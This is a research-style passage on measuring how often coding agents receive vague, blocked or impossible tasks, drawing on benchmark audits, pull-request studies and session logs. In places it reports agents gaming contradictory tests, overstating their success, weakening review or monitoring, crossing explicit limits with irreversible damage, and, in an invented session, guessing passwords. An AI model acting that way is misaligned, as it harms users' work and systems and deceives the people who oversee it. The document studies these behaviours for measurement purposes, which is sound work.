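In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user had noticed that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting is obsolete, in exact wording that includes two version numbers. The developers had chosen that wording in a discussion of the fix that the agent cannot see. OpenAI calls the task nearly impossible, but the user's original request was only vague, and a developer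 could have clarified it with one question.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used annotators' comments to identify what was missing from 112 severely underspecified issues. Of these, 37% lacked information about how to carry out the change, 12% lacked steps to reproduce the bug, and 3% lacked details of the software version or environment. Issues also lacked information about the error or a statement of the expected behaviour. One of these was missing from 65% of issues and the other from 33%, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which is which.

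Missing information makes success less likely but not impossible. When the same researchers removed details from well-specified issues, their agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 trials. An agent can often recover what it needs from the code, or guess correctly. Underspecified tasks therefore should not be assigned the harm rate for impossible ones.

Real underspecified issues also tend to contain more detail than the ones researchers create. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) compared issues that annotators had found underspecified with complete issues that a language model had shortened. The real ones contained more code snippets, error messages, links and instructions for reproducing the bug. Experiments with shortened issues may therefore exaggerate the effect of ordinary vagueness. The models in this study did not ask questions unless the prompt told them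 to, so a vague issue from a tracker is more likely to lead to a guess than to an escalation.

### How often the tests are at fault

The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept after the 2024 review became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, from that February, prompted by slowing progress on the benchmark. It covered the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

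They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix with another name for the function failed at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. One original fix had dealt with three separate issues, and the task described only one of them.
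- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. Flawed tests cause such failures, so they are bound to be more common in this group than in the rest of the set. The percentage corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum for the whole set, because the audit did not check the other 362. The 2024 review was strict but still missed many flaws, since none of these 82 tasks had received a severe rating from any of its three annotators.

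SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark with longer tasks, also drawn from the history of real projects. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and classified 249 as broken (34.1%).

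This audit comes closer to a frequency for the whole benchmark because its filter covered every task. However, the 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed further, so both counts leave out any flaws it missed. Both counts also include tasks made easier by tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Without those tasks, the share in which correct work may fail is about 23% to 25%.

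Only some of the remaining tasks are impossible in the sense that the request and the tests contradict each other. OpenAI lists misleading instructions, which can contradict the tests, separately from overly strict tests and missing requirements. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests may explain many of those passes.

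Many of these flaws arise because the benchmarks reuse old material. People wrote the issues as part of a conversation with the maintainers, and they wrote the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI says this is why the descriptions, code and tests often don't fit together as isolated tasks. A user asking for a fix would not usually attach hidden tests from a solution that does not exist yet, so broken tasks are probably more common in benchmarks than among real requests.

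The agents in *ImpossibleBench* could read the contradictory tests and saw them fail repeatedly. An agent working on an ordinary SWE-bench task can't see the hidden tests, so it gets no such feedback when one is flawed. It finishes, reports success and fails the grading afterwards. Combining the 30% rate of broken tasks from SWE-bench Pro with a cheating rate of 54% or 76% from *ImpossibleBench* would therefore badly overestimate harm, even if every broken task were impossible.

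### Why maintainers reject agents' work

Agents now submit proposed changes, called pull requests, to public projects, so the trackers also contain the outcomes of real agent tasks. Maintainers either merge a pull request into the project's code or close it without merging. A pull request closed without merging might show that the agent's task was invalid, obsolete or already done.

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Maintainers rejected 92 of them (16.2%). Maintainers also rejected 51 (9.0%) of a matching set of 567 that people had written without such a tool, mostly in the same projects and by the same developers, so some rejections are a normal part of running a project. Of the 92 rejected agent pull requests, 59 (64.1%) were closed without explanation.

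Four later studies draw on AIDev, a much larger collection of agents' pull requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers had merged 71.48% of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's main subset. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only pull requests on which a person had commented. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) cover only bug fixes.

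| Study | Rejected pull requests in the sample | Overtaken by other work, or obsolete | No known reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 15.2% | 64.1% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | 30.1%, including low-priority issues | 4.0% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 5.9% | 49.3% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | Part of the 31.2% with causes in the project's workflow | 33.1% |
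| Ehsani and colleagues | 600, of which 38 were no longer accessible | 23%, duplicates only | 38%, closed without any real review |

None of the five studies has a category for requests that turned out to be invalid or impossible. The nearest equivalents are rare. Abujadallah and colleagues found two cases of misunderstood requirements among 306, and Ehsani and colleagues found seven pull requests whose descriptions showed a misunderstanding of the task. Another 24 pull requests added features that the maintainers did not want, but unwanted features can usually be built.

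Work that someone else has already done is better documented. Alam and colleagues found that another pull request had resolved the same issue in 72 of their 326 cases (22.1%), and they classed 26 more (8.0%) as low-priority or obsolete. Maintainers closed 26.1% of all the agents' fixes without merging them, so these two groups make up about 7.8% of all fixes. The corresponding share is about 2.7% in the study by Abujadallah and colleagues and 2.5% in the one by Watanabe and colleagues.

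Even these shares overstate how often an agent starts on a task that is already obsolete, because Alam and colleagues include fixes that someone else made in parallel with the agent. In one of their examples, later code changes had removed the problem, so the issue may well have been valid when the agent received it. Such a task is solvable under the definitions used for the weighted sum, even though the agent's work was wasted.

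Two studies of rejected bug fixes from the same collection reached very different results, which is reason for caution about the method. Alam and colleagues found no reason for rejection in 4.0% of cases, while Abujadallah and colleagues found none in 49.3%. Only Alam and colleagues included OpenAI Codex, but excluding it would raise their share of fixes overtaken by another pull request from 22.1% to about 27%, further from the other study's share. They also checked linked issues to see whether another change had resolved them, which may have uncovered reasons missing from the discussion. The two people who labelled the cases for Abujadallah and colleagues disagreed on 93 of the 306.

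Invalid requests could account for almost none of the unexplained closures or for most of them. These closures make up 10.4% of the pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied and about 23% of the fixes in the population that Abujadallah and colleagues sampled. It would be wrong to apply the proportions among the explained cases to all cases, because maintainers may be especially unlikely to comment on a request that made no sense.

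Pull requests provide even less evidence about blocked tasks. Abujadallah and colleagues found three cases (1.0%) in which the agent had reached a limit on the number of requests it could make, and 23 (7.5%) in which it had crashed, become unreachable or produced faulty output. Reaching a limit fits the definition of a blocked task, because someone must grant the agent more capacity, but a crash may have nothing to do with the task. An agent that finds a folder write-protected and stops may never open a pull request, so these counts are least likely to include the tasks on which agents behave best.

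### Why an unsolved task may still be possible

Another way to look for impossible tasks is to collect the ones that every agent failed. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Of these tasks, 55 (11%) were solved by no agent, 29 by every agent, and 416 by some but not all.

All 55 tasks have a known solution, because each includes a developer's accepted fix. For 12 of them, the fix changes at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators estimated that each would take less than an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the best agents located the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. They attribute the failure in ten of the 12 to poor judgment about where in the program to intervene or how far the change should go.

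One of these bugs is in the plotting library Matplotlib. On certain high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution internally. Saving the figure stores the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again each time someone saves and reopens it. The official three-line fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent instead tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that control the display.

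This explanation does not rule out flawed tests. An agent that fixes a bug in an unexpected place can fail because its fix is wrong or because the tests accept only one approach. Solutions to the 12 unsolved tasks had to pass an average of 2.42 previously failing tests, compared with 1.24 for 25 similar tasks that every agent solved, and more tests leave more room for an unstated requirement. In one of the 12, the agent appears to have followed the fix proposed in the issue, whereas the developers had redesigned the code.

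The two audits of SWE-bench Verified together show that agents solve some broken tasks. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 tasks, but only 55 tasks went unsolved by all 19 agents, so at least 27 of the flawed tasks must have been solved by at least one agent. An agent can solve a flawed task by guessing a hidden requirement or by having seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it knew about a setting from the project's release notes, although the task description never mentioned it.

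The number of unsolved tasks also depends on which agents try them and how many times. The 19 agents ranged from one that solved 15.1% of the tasks to one that solved 79.2%, and each had a single run per task. If every agent had a 10% chance of solving a certain task, and their results were independent, there would still be a 13.5% chance that all 19 failed. Newer models or repeated attempts could shrink the group of 55 without any change in the tasks. The 11% therefore measures what these agents could do in 2026 or earlier, and it would be a mistake to use it as the frequency weight for impossible tasks.

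### The range of frequencies and the direction of the errors

The trackers support rough ranges for four quantities. None of them measures impossible tasks directly.

| Quantity | Range | Why it may be too high for requests to agents | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports that developers could not reproduce | About 17% of bug reports | Some bugs are real, and users of agents have often seen the bug themselves | The label does not cover invalid reports |
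| Issues with an underspecified description | 12.8% to 38.3% of benchmark issues | The upper figure needs only one severe rating out of three, and a user in a live session can supply missing details | Benchmarks keep only issues that somebody managed to fix |
| Tasks with flawed tests or descriptions | 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified as a floor; about 30% of SWE-bench Pro; up to 68.3% of the original SWE-bench | Many flaws come from hidden tests that a user would not supply | Reviewers did not examine every task closely in the 2026 audits |
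| Agents' pull requests that other work had overtaken, or that were obsolete | 2.5% to 7.8% of pull requests | The task may have been sound when the agent began | Many closures have no explanation, and an agent that stops early may leave no pull request |

These shares cannot be added, because the same request may be vague, hard to reproduce and subject to a flawed test. Their units also differ. The first three rows are shares of written issues or of the tasks made from them, and the last is a share of pull requests, whereas most laboratory harm rates are per run.

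Issue trackers do not provide enough evidence to estimate the frequency of impossible tasks within a usefully narrow range. The benchmarks exclude requests that nobody could fulfil, and the pull-request studies have no category for them. Given the unexplained closures, such requests could account for anywhere from almost none to more than a fifth of agents' fixes. Underspecified requests are clearly common enough to need their own weight. That weight should probably be higher for an agent that takes issues from a public tracker with no one to ask than for one whose user is present and knows the code.

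## What public logs of coding sessions show

Unlike issue trackers, session logs record what users ask agents to do and how users react to the results. Some developers publish these logs with their code, and researchers have used them to count how often the work goes wrong. Most of these counts are based on users' complaints, so the counts are hard to turn into frequency weights.

### How researchers found 16,118 complaints

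In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, each holding a project's code and its history. They found 14,789 of these sessions by searching GitHub for files created by SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents as text. Those sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from an early version of *SWE-chat*. About 60% of all the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

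The researchers used the language model GPT-5.4 in three steps:

1. The model read each session as a whole and recorded every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, with quotations as evidence. This produced 29,896 records.
2. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each record, and kept 16,118 (53.9%). The most common fault, in 35.68% of the discarded records, was a claim that the agent had not done something, when the log might simply not show the action.
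3. The model then labelled each episode by what went wrong, the cause, the damage and whether anyone fixed it.

Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the model had covered 30 sessions, and the average score was 1.77 out of 2. The number of complaints is therefore fairly reliable.

The labels are less reliable. When two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes, they agreed on the cause in 65% of cases and on the severity of the damage in 71%. After they settled their disagreements, the model's labels matched theirs for 72% of causes and 64% of severity ratings. Some of the mismatches on cause may be partial, because an episode could have two causes and only an exact match counted.

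### Why a share of complaints is not a share of requests

The researchers used seven labels for causes. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some episodes have two.

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% |
| The agent acted before gathering enough information | 11.11% |
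| The agent did more than the developer had asked | 9.47% |
| The agent lost track of earlier context | 4.30% |
| The agent's default habits overrode a stated preference | 2.44% |

In one underspecified case, a developer asked whether the agent could "paginate" a web page. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then had to ask how to get to the next page.

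Underspecified instructions were a cause in about 2,480 episodes, or 12 per 100 sessions. The study counts a vague request only if the agent guessed wrong and the developer noticed and complained in the chat. It leaves out vague requests where the agent guessed right or asked a question, and those where the developer fixed the result without complaining. The figures therefore don't show that 15% of requests, or 12% of sessions, are underspecified.

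The share of complaints caused by vague requests reveals little about how often developers write them. In an invented example, developers make 1,000 requests, of which 200 are vague, and complain about the results of 20 of the vague ones. If they also make 110 complaints for other reasons, vague requests account for 15.4% of complaints. The share would be the same if only 50 requests had been vague and developers had complained about 20 of those. If a better agent then made half as many wrong guesses, vague requests would cause fewer complaints even though developers wrote just as many. Tang and colleagues found that complaints per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, but this doesn't show that developers had started to write clearer requests.

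Using the 15.36% as a frequency weight would also count the agent's mistakes twice. A laboratory harm rate applies to all runs on a type of task, including the ones that go well. The complaints come only from runs that went badly, so multiplying the 15.36% by a harm rate would give a meaningless number.

The study's figures imply a rough minimum for the share of requests that are vague. It found 0.132 episodes per user message in editors and 0.051 on the command line. Underspecified instructions were a cause in 17.65% of the editor episodes and 11.15% of the command-line ones, or about 2.3 and 0.6 such complaints per 100 messages. The true share is probably higher, although several complaints can stem from one request and many messages are only short follow-ups.

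### How much damage the complaints describe

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust because of the agent's mistake. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one per 1,870 sessions.

In most of these 11 cases, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. One agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. Another was supposed to enable passwordless logins but changed the cloud configuration in a way that destroyed existing user accounts. Five of the 11 cases affected systems outside the project, compared with 3% of the cases with reversible damage.

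The figure of one per 1,870 is very uncertain because the model did worst on the severity label. When the researchers repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2% of episodes, which is still consistent with a rate almost 30 times as high as 0.07%. The count also excludes damage that the developer did not notice or mention.

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce had a language model judge whole transcripts of 8,600 sessions, whether or not the user had objected. The sessions came from *SWE-chat* and Transluce's own coding work. In 1.9% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, the judge found a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission, for example by adding code to the main version of a project. In 1.8%, it found a severe case of an agent overstating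 its success.

These rates are more than 30 times as high as the rate of damage that was hard to reverse. Part of the gap exists because Transluce also counts flagrant conduct without serious consequences. But users can't complain about a disabled test if they don't know about it, so complaints are a particularly poor guide to this kind of harm. Neither study reports how often the harm occurred on blocked or impossible tasks.

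### Where blocked and impossible tasks disappear

None of the seven causes covers a blocked environment. If an agent can't write to a folder and the developer complains that nothing has changed, the person or model labelling the episode has to attribute the problem to the agent or the instruction, or choose "cannot determine". The closest label for what went wrong is "operational execution error", which applies to 2.87% of episodes. It covers mistakes that a more careful agent could have avoided, such as using a command that the user's system doesn't support.

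The 26.85% of episodes with no clear cause number about 4,330, or 21 per 100 sessions. Blocked tasks could account for many of them or almost none. The researchers shortened the agent's messages before analysis, to as little as 500 characters each in very long sessions, which may have removed error messages that would have explained the problem.

One small clue about impossible tasks comes from an early version of the labels, which had a separate category for inconsistent instructions. It applied to 0.11% of episodes, and the researchers merged it into "underspecified instruction" because it was so rare. If that share held for all 16,118 episodes, it would correspond to about 18 cases, or one per 1,160 sessions. This suggests that developers seldom complain about an agent's response to contradictory instructions. It doesn't measure how often they write such instructions, and a conflict between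 a request and a test might well have received another label.

### Why sessions are not independent

Problems tend to recur in the same repository. A session had at least one complaint in 51.9% of cases when the session before it did, and in 33.6% when the session before it had none. Repositories differ in their users, their code and the agents they use, so this does not mean that one bad session causes the next.

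The difference between the two figures implies a correlation of about 0.18 between neighbouring sessions, which makes any rate taken from these logs more uncertain. If the correlation fades quickly over successive sessions, the 20,574 sessions are about as informative as 14,200 independent ones. If it instead reflects lasting differences between repositories, which had 12.6 sessions each on average, they are only as informative as about 6,600. The equivalent number could be even lower, because some repositories contributed far more sessions than others.

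Blocked tasks may be even more clustered than complaints in general. Among neighbouring sessions that both had complaints, an operational error was about four times as likely as usual in the second session if the first had one, the strongest repetition of any type of problem. A missing password or a read-only folder would plausibly also block session after session until someone fixed it. Two organisations using the same agent could then meet blocked tasks at very different rates, and an average over all users would not describe either of them well.

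### What pushback measures

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues sorted users' messages into corrections, rejections, reports that something didn't work, and messages that moved the work forward. Users pushed back in one of the first three ways in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, so users pushed back roughly 15 times as often as it asked.

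This is far more than the 0.051 complaints per message that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, even though many of their sessions came from the same collection. The first release of *SWE-chat*, with 6,000 sessions, already showed pushback in 41% of turns, about eight times that rate. The gap comes mostly from the definitions. A user who writes "actually, let's do X instead" has pushed back under the *SWE-chat* definition, even if the agent did exactly as it was told. Tang and colleagues require evidence that the agent departed from what the developer wanted, and they count each episode once, however many messages it takes to resolve.

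The pushback labels also contain errors. Baumann and colleagues used a small, cheap model to label the messages, and it agreed with people on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. A rate of 45.7% measured this way could easily be off by several percentage points.

The researchers also had a model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 12.5% of sessions scored below 50. They read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions. Most often, either the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent delivered anything useful, or the agent had produced work unrelated to the request. Blocked tasks could have caused some of the interruptions, but nobody labelled the sessions for this.

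### A company's logs without the complaints

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied the coding assistant that Meta provides to its own developers. They first read hundreds of runs that users had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. They then had language models look for the same problems in about 42,900 runs chosen at random over five weeks, whether or not the user had complained.

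| Problem | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| The agent repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly | 14.02% |
| The agent made changes nobody had requested | 6.62% |
| The agent got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

Because the runs were sampled at random, these rates can be read as shares of all runs, which the weighted sum needs. But they classify runs by the agent's behaviour, not by the type of task. *Wink* defines a tool failure as the agent's own error, such as a missing or invalid argument. An agent that keeps trying to write to a protected folder might be counted under loops or tool failures, while one that notices the problem and stops would not be counted. The rates also depend on the model. Loops occurred in 2.18% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% with Claude Opus 4.5, although the developers' environments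 were presumably no more obstructive for Opus.

The paper's most useful evidence on blocked tasks comes from a test in which the system sent the agent a hint, hidden from the user, when it detected a problem. Of 10,554 runs with hints, 1,593 (15%) did not recover. The researchers read some of these failures and attributed 19% to faults in the editor or the tools and 11% to hard conflicts between versions of the code. If the 19% is representative, about 2.9% of runs with a hint were stuck on a technical fault. If the system sent hints in 29.2% of all runs, about 0.8% of all runs would have been both given a hint and stuck on such a fault.

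This estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Nanda and colleagues do not report how many failed runs they read, and some of the faults may have been temporary. Runs in which a blocked agent stopped without misbehaving are also missing. The models that detected the problems had to be right in at least 80% of the cases they flagged, so up to a fifth could be false alarms.

### Who is missing from the public logs

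The public logs cover only a tiny part of all work with coding agents. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026 with 13 million sessions from 3.2 million users, while the public dataset *SWE-chat* has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. A sample that small would be adequate if its users were typical, but they all installed a new logging tool and agreed to publish their conversations. About 16% of the *SWE-chat* sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool.

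Public logs contain almost no private company code. Agents working on such code may face stricter permissions, internal package servers and databases they can't reach, so blocked tasks could be more common than in public projects. *Wink* covers this sort of environment, but only at one company. Anthropic and OpenAI also see private work in their own usage data.

*SWE-chat* also omits sessions that developers abandon when an agent hits an obstacle, because its collection tool publishes a session only when the developer saves code from that session to the project. The success ratings in the collection average 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculated that the average would be 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero. Blocked and impossible tasks are probably more common among abandoned sessions, so their share in the public logs is likely too low.

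The logs also contain little unattended work, in which a blocked agent has nobody to ask. Baumann and colleagues removed sessions that seemed to come from automated bots, and users can complain only if they are watching the agent.

### How to measure blocked and impossible tasks directly

Researchers could get much better frequency weights from existing logs by labelling a random sample of requests by type of task, regardless of whether anyone complained. The request is a better unit than the session because one session can contain several types of task.

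Searching the logs for error messages would not be enough to identify blocked tasks. In the strict security setting that Davidovich and colleagues tested, at least one action was refused in 67.8% of runs on blocked tasks, and the remaining third had no recorded refusal. Refusals also occurred in 14.4% of runs on tasks that the restrictions did not affect. Because there were far more of these tasks, only about one in six runs with a refusal was on a blocked task.

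Each request therefore needs a judgment, which a person or a model could make as follows:

1. **Find the request.** Mark each message that sets a new task. Treat a message that only continues the previous task as part of it.
2. **Define completion.** List what a correct result must satisfy, using only what the user has asked for so far. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which builds simulated users from recorded sessions, similarly gives its model the desired result as numbered clauses and a description of what the environment can do.
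3. **Find the evidence.** Mark the first step at which the log shows that something prevents completion, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues did in their experiments. If the obstacle disappears after a retry, ignore it.
4. **Choose the type.** Find the smallest change that would allow a correct result: information for an underspecified task, access for a blocked one, different requirements for an impossible one. A task with a wrong description or test that can still be completed is broken. If several types apply, record them all and use a fixed order of priority to choose the main one.
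5. **Record the outcome.** Note whether the agent finished, guessed, escalated or gave up, and whether the user complained.
6. **Record harm separately.** Ideally, someone else does this, so that a shocking action does not influence the choice of type.

The labels also need a "cannot determine" option and a mark for close calls. Transluce's judge has to flag a case as a "tough call" if repeated judgments would split about evenly.

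The following invented session, from a developer working on an online shop, shows how this would work.

| What happens | How to label it |
|---|---|
| The developer asks the agent to add the date to a list of orders. The shop stores both an order date and a delivery date. | First request. One question would settle which date to use, so it is underspecified. |
| The agent adds the order date, and the developer moves on. | The agent guessed. No complaint, no harm. |
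| The developer asks the agent to run the database tests. The database refuses the connection, and the agent finds that the password is in a store it cannot open. | Second request. The agent needs access, so it is blocked. The evidence is sufficient once the agent finds that it cannot open the store. |
| The agent tries two common passwords and then reports the problem. The developer, who has not noticed the attempts, supplies the password, and the tests run. | Harm after sufficient evidence, followed by escalation. No complaint. |
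| One test fails because it allows only three columns, and the date is the fourth. The developer asks the agent to make all tests pass, keep the date and leave the tests alone. | Third request. The three conditions contradict each other, so it is impossible. |
| The agent explains the conflict and stops. | Escalation, no harm, no complaint. |
| The developer tells the agent to change the test instead. The agent misspells the column's name, the developer complains, and the agent corrects it. | Fourth request. The requirements have changed, and the new task is solvable. One complaint, no harm. |

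A study of complaints would find one episode in this session, about the only solvable request. It would miss the underspecified, blocked and impossible requests and the attempts to guess a password.

Real sessions are harder to label because whether a request is impossible may depend on code that the log doesn't show. *SWE-chat* helps because it links sessions to saved versions of the code, and other researchers have already turned some of its sessions into tasks that an agent can rerun. Saved code doesn't restore passwords, permissions or private servers, so "cannot determine" will probably remain a common label for blocked tasks.

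Rare types also require very accurate labels. Suppose 1% of requests are impossible and the labeller wrongly marks 2% of the others as impossible. Even if the labeller finds every real case, the estimated frequency would be about 3%, and two thirds of the marked requests would be false alarms. Someone would therefore have to recheck every request marked as impossible. Transluce did something similar by having a second model argue against each severe finding. Someone would also have to recheck a sample of the remaining requests to estimate how many real cases the labeller missed.

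Researchers would need a large but manageable sample. Measuring a frequency of 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 independent requests. If requests from the same repository are as closely related as the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the number could rise to about 4,700. Sampling only one request per repository would avoid most of this problem, but researchers would then have to reweight the results, because busy projects generate far more requests than quiet ones.

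## What developers report from their own usage data

AI developers see far more agent traffic than anyone else, including private work missing from public logs. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several analyses of this traffic, but none gives the share of tasks that are blocked or impossible. The closest substitutes are how often agents stop to ask for something, how often people interrupt them, and how often sessions fail.

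### How Anthropic classified its traffic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers use to run their own agents on Claude. The other is a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions from Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, so it corresponds roughly to one request. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

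Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' conversations, so Claude classified the data. For each stop or interruption in Claude Code, it read the surrounding part of the session, identified a reason and grouped similar reasons. The researchers then merged some groups and edited their names. For the API, Claude judged each tool call separately on points including how risky it was, whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone.

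### Why Claude Code stops and why people interrupt it

The table shows the most common reasons on each side.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude took too long, froze or did too much | 17% |
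| To ask what a vague or incomplete request meant | 13% | They could manage alone with the help they had | 7% |
| To ask for a login, token or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The left-hand figures make sense only as shares of the times Claude stopped for input from the user, which means Claude lacked access in 12% of those stops, not 12% of all turns. Anthropic's caption describes the sample as completed turns, but the five reasons add up to 92%. If these were shares of all turns, Claude would have simply finished the work in at most 8% of them.

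A justified request for credentials indicates a blocked task, even if the user supplies the password within seconds. Other rows may also include blocked tasks. For example, an agent that can't run the tests itself might ask the user to run them, and Claude could have classified that stop as gathering test results. No row covers impossible tasks. If Claude stopped because a request contradicted a test, the stop could be counted under choices between approaches, vague requests or the 8% with less common reasons.

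Interruptions are even harder to interpret. Some of the 17% that people blamed on slow or excessive work may have happened because the agent was stuck at an obstacle, but a slow server would look the same. Many interruptions have nothing to do with whether the task can be done. In one session collected by Baumann and colleagues, a user asked an agent to change a project's README file, but it started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

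The number of interruptions also depends on the user and the model. Anthropic found that users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. New users more often approve each action in advance, so they have less need to interrupt. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the decline is not evidence that staff gave it fewer blocked tasks.

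### From shares of stops to shares of turns

Turning the 12% into a rough frequency weight requires knowing how often Claude stops to ask. Anthropic shows this only in a chart, by task complexity. It states that Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, gives the rates for the most complex tasks as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

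In the public sessions in *SWE-chat*, Claude asked questions at a much lower rate, in about 3% of turns, and people interrupted more often than Claude asked. Different users and tasks could explain the gap. The definitions may also differ, since *SWE-chat* counted uses of a dedicated question tool, which would leave out a question at the end of an ordinary reply.

If 12% of these questions are requests for access, Claude asks for access in 0.4% to 2.0% of turns. The range for vague requests is 0.4% to 2.1%. These figures are very rough because the lower ends combine Anthropic's breakdown with someone else's sessions, and the upper ends rely on a second-hand number for the hardest tasks. Anthropic's breakdown may also cover more kinds of stop than its count of clarification questions, in which case both ranges are too low.

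At Meta, 0.8% of runs had both a hint and a technical fault, and that figure falls within the range for access. It is weak support for the range at best, because a missing password and a faulty editor are different problems.

### Why stopping to ask is an imperfect sign

A count of requests for access misses every blocked task on which the agent doesn't ask. If all the agent's requests are justified, the relationship is:

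share of turns that are blocked = share of turns with a request for access ÷ share of blocked turns in which the agent asks for access

Suppose an agent asks for access in 1% of turns. If it asks every time it is blocked, 1% of turns are blocked. If it asks only one time in ten when blocked, 10% are. An agent that never asks would show zero requests, however many blocked tasks it meets.

The experiments by Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest how much the second factor can vary between models. GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped on its own when it met a persistent barrier, but the harness had to cut off Claude Haiku 4.5 in 90.4% of its runs. A log of voluntary stops would have left out at least nine in ten of Haiku's blocked runs. No user was available to answer questions in that experiment, so Haiku may well stop more often when one is present.

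Models also differ in how readily they ask questions in general. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models for 100 sessions each on work drawn from seven office tasks in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Using questions to measure how often tasks are unclear would therefore give three very different estimates for the same kind of work.

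The trend over time may be misleading for the same reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while a newer internal model "often kept trying". It gives no count of either behaviour. If other new models are similarly persistent, requests for help will become rarer even if users assign just as many blocked tasks. The post also mentions no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after OpenAI restored access to the model, but readers cannot calculate a rate without the number of runs.

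Agents also ask unnecessary questions, which pushes the error the other way. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had no connection to any requirement. A stop labelled as clarifying a vague request therefore doesn't prove that the request was vague, though agents working for real users may ask better questions.

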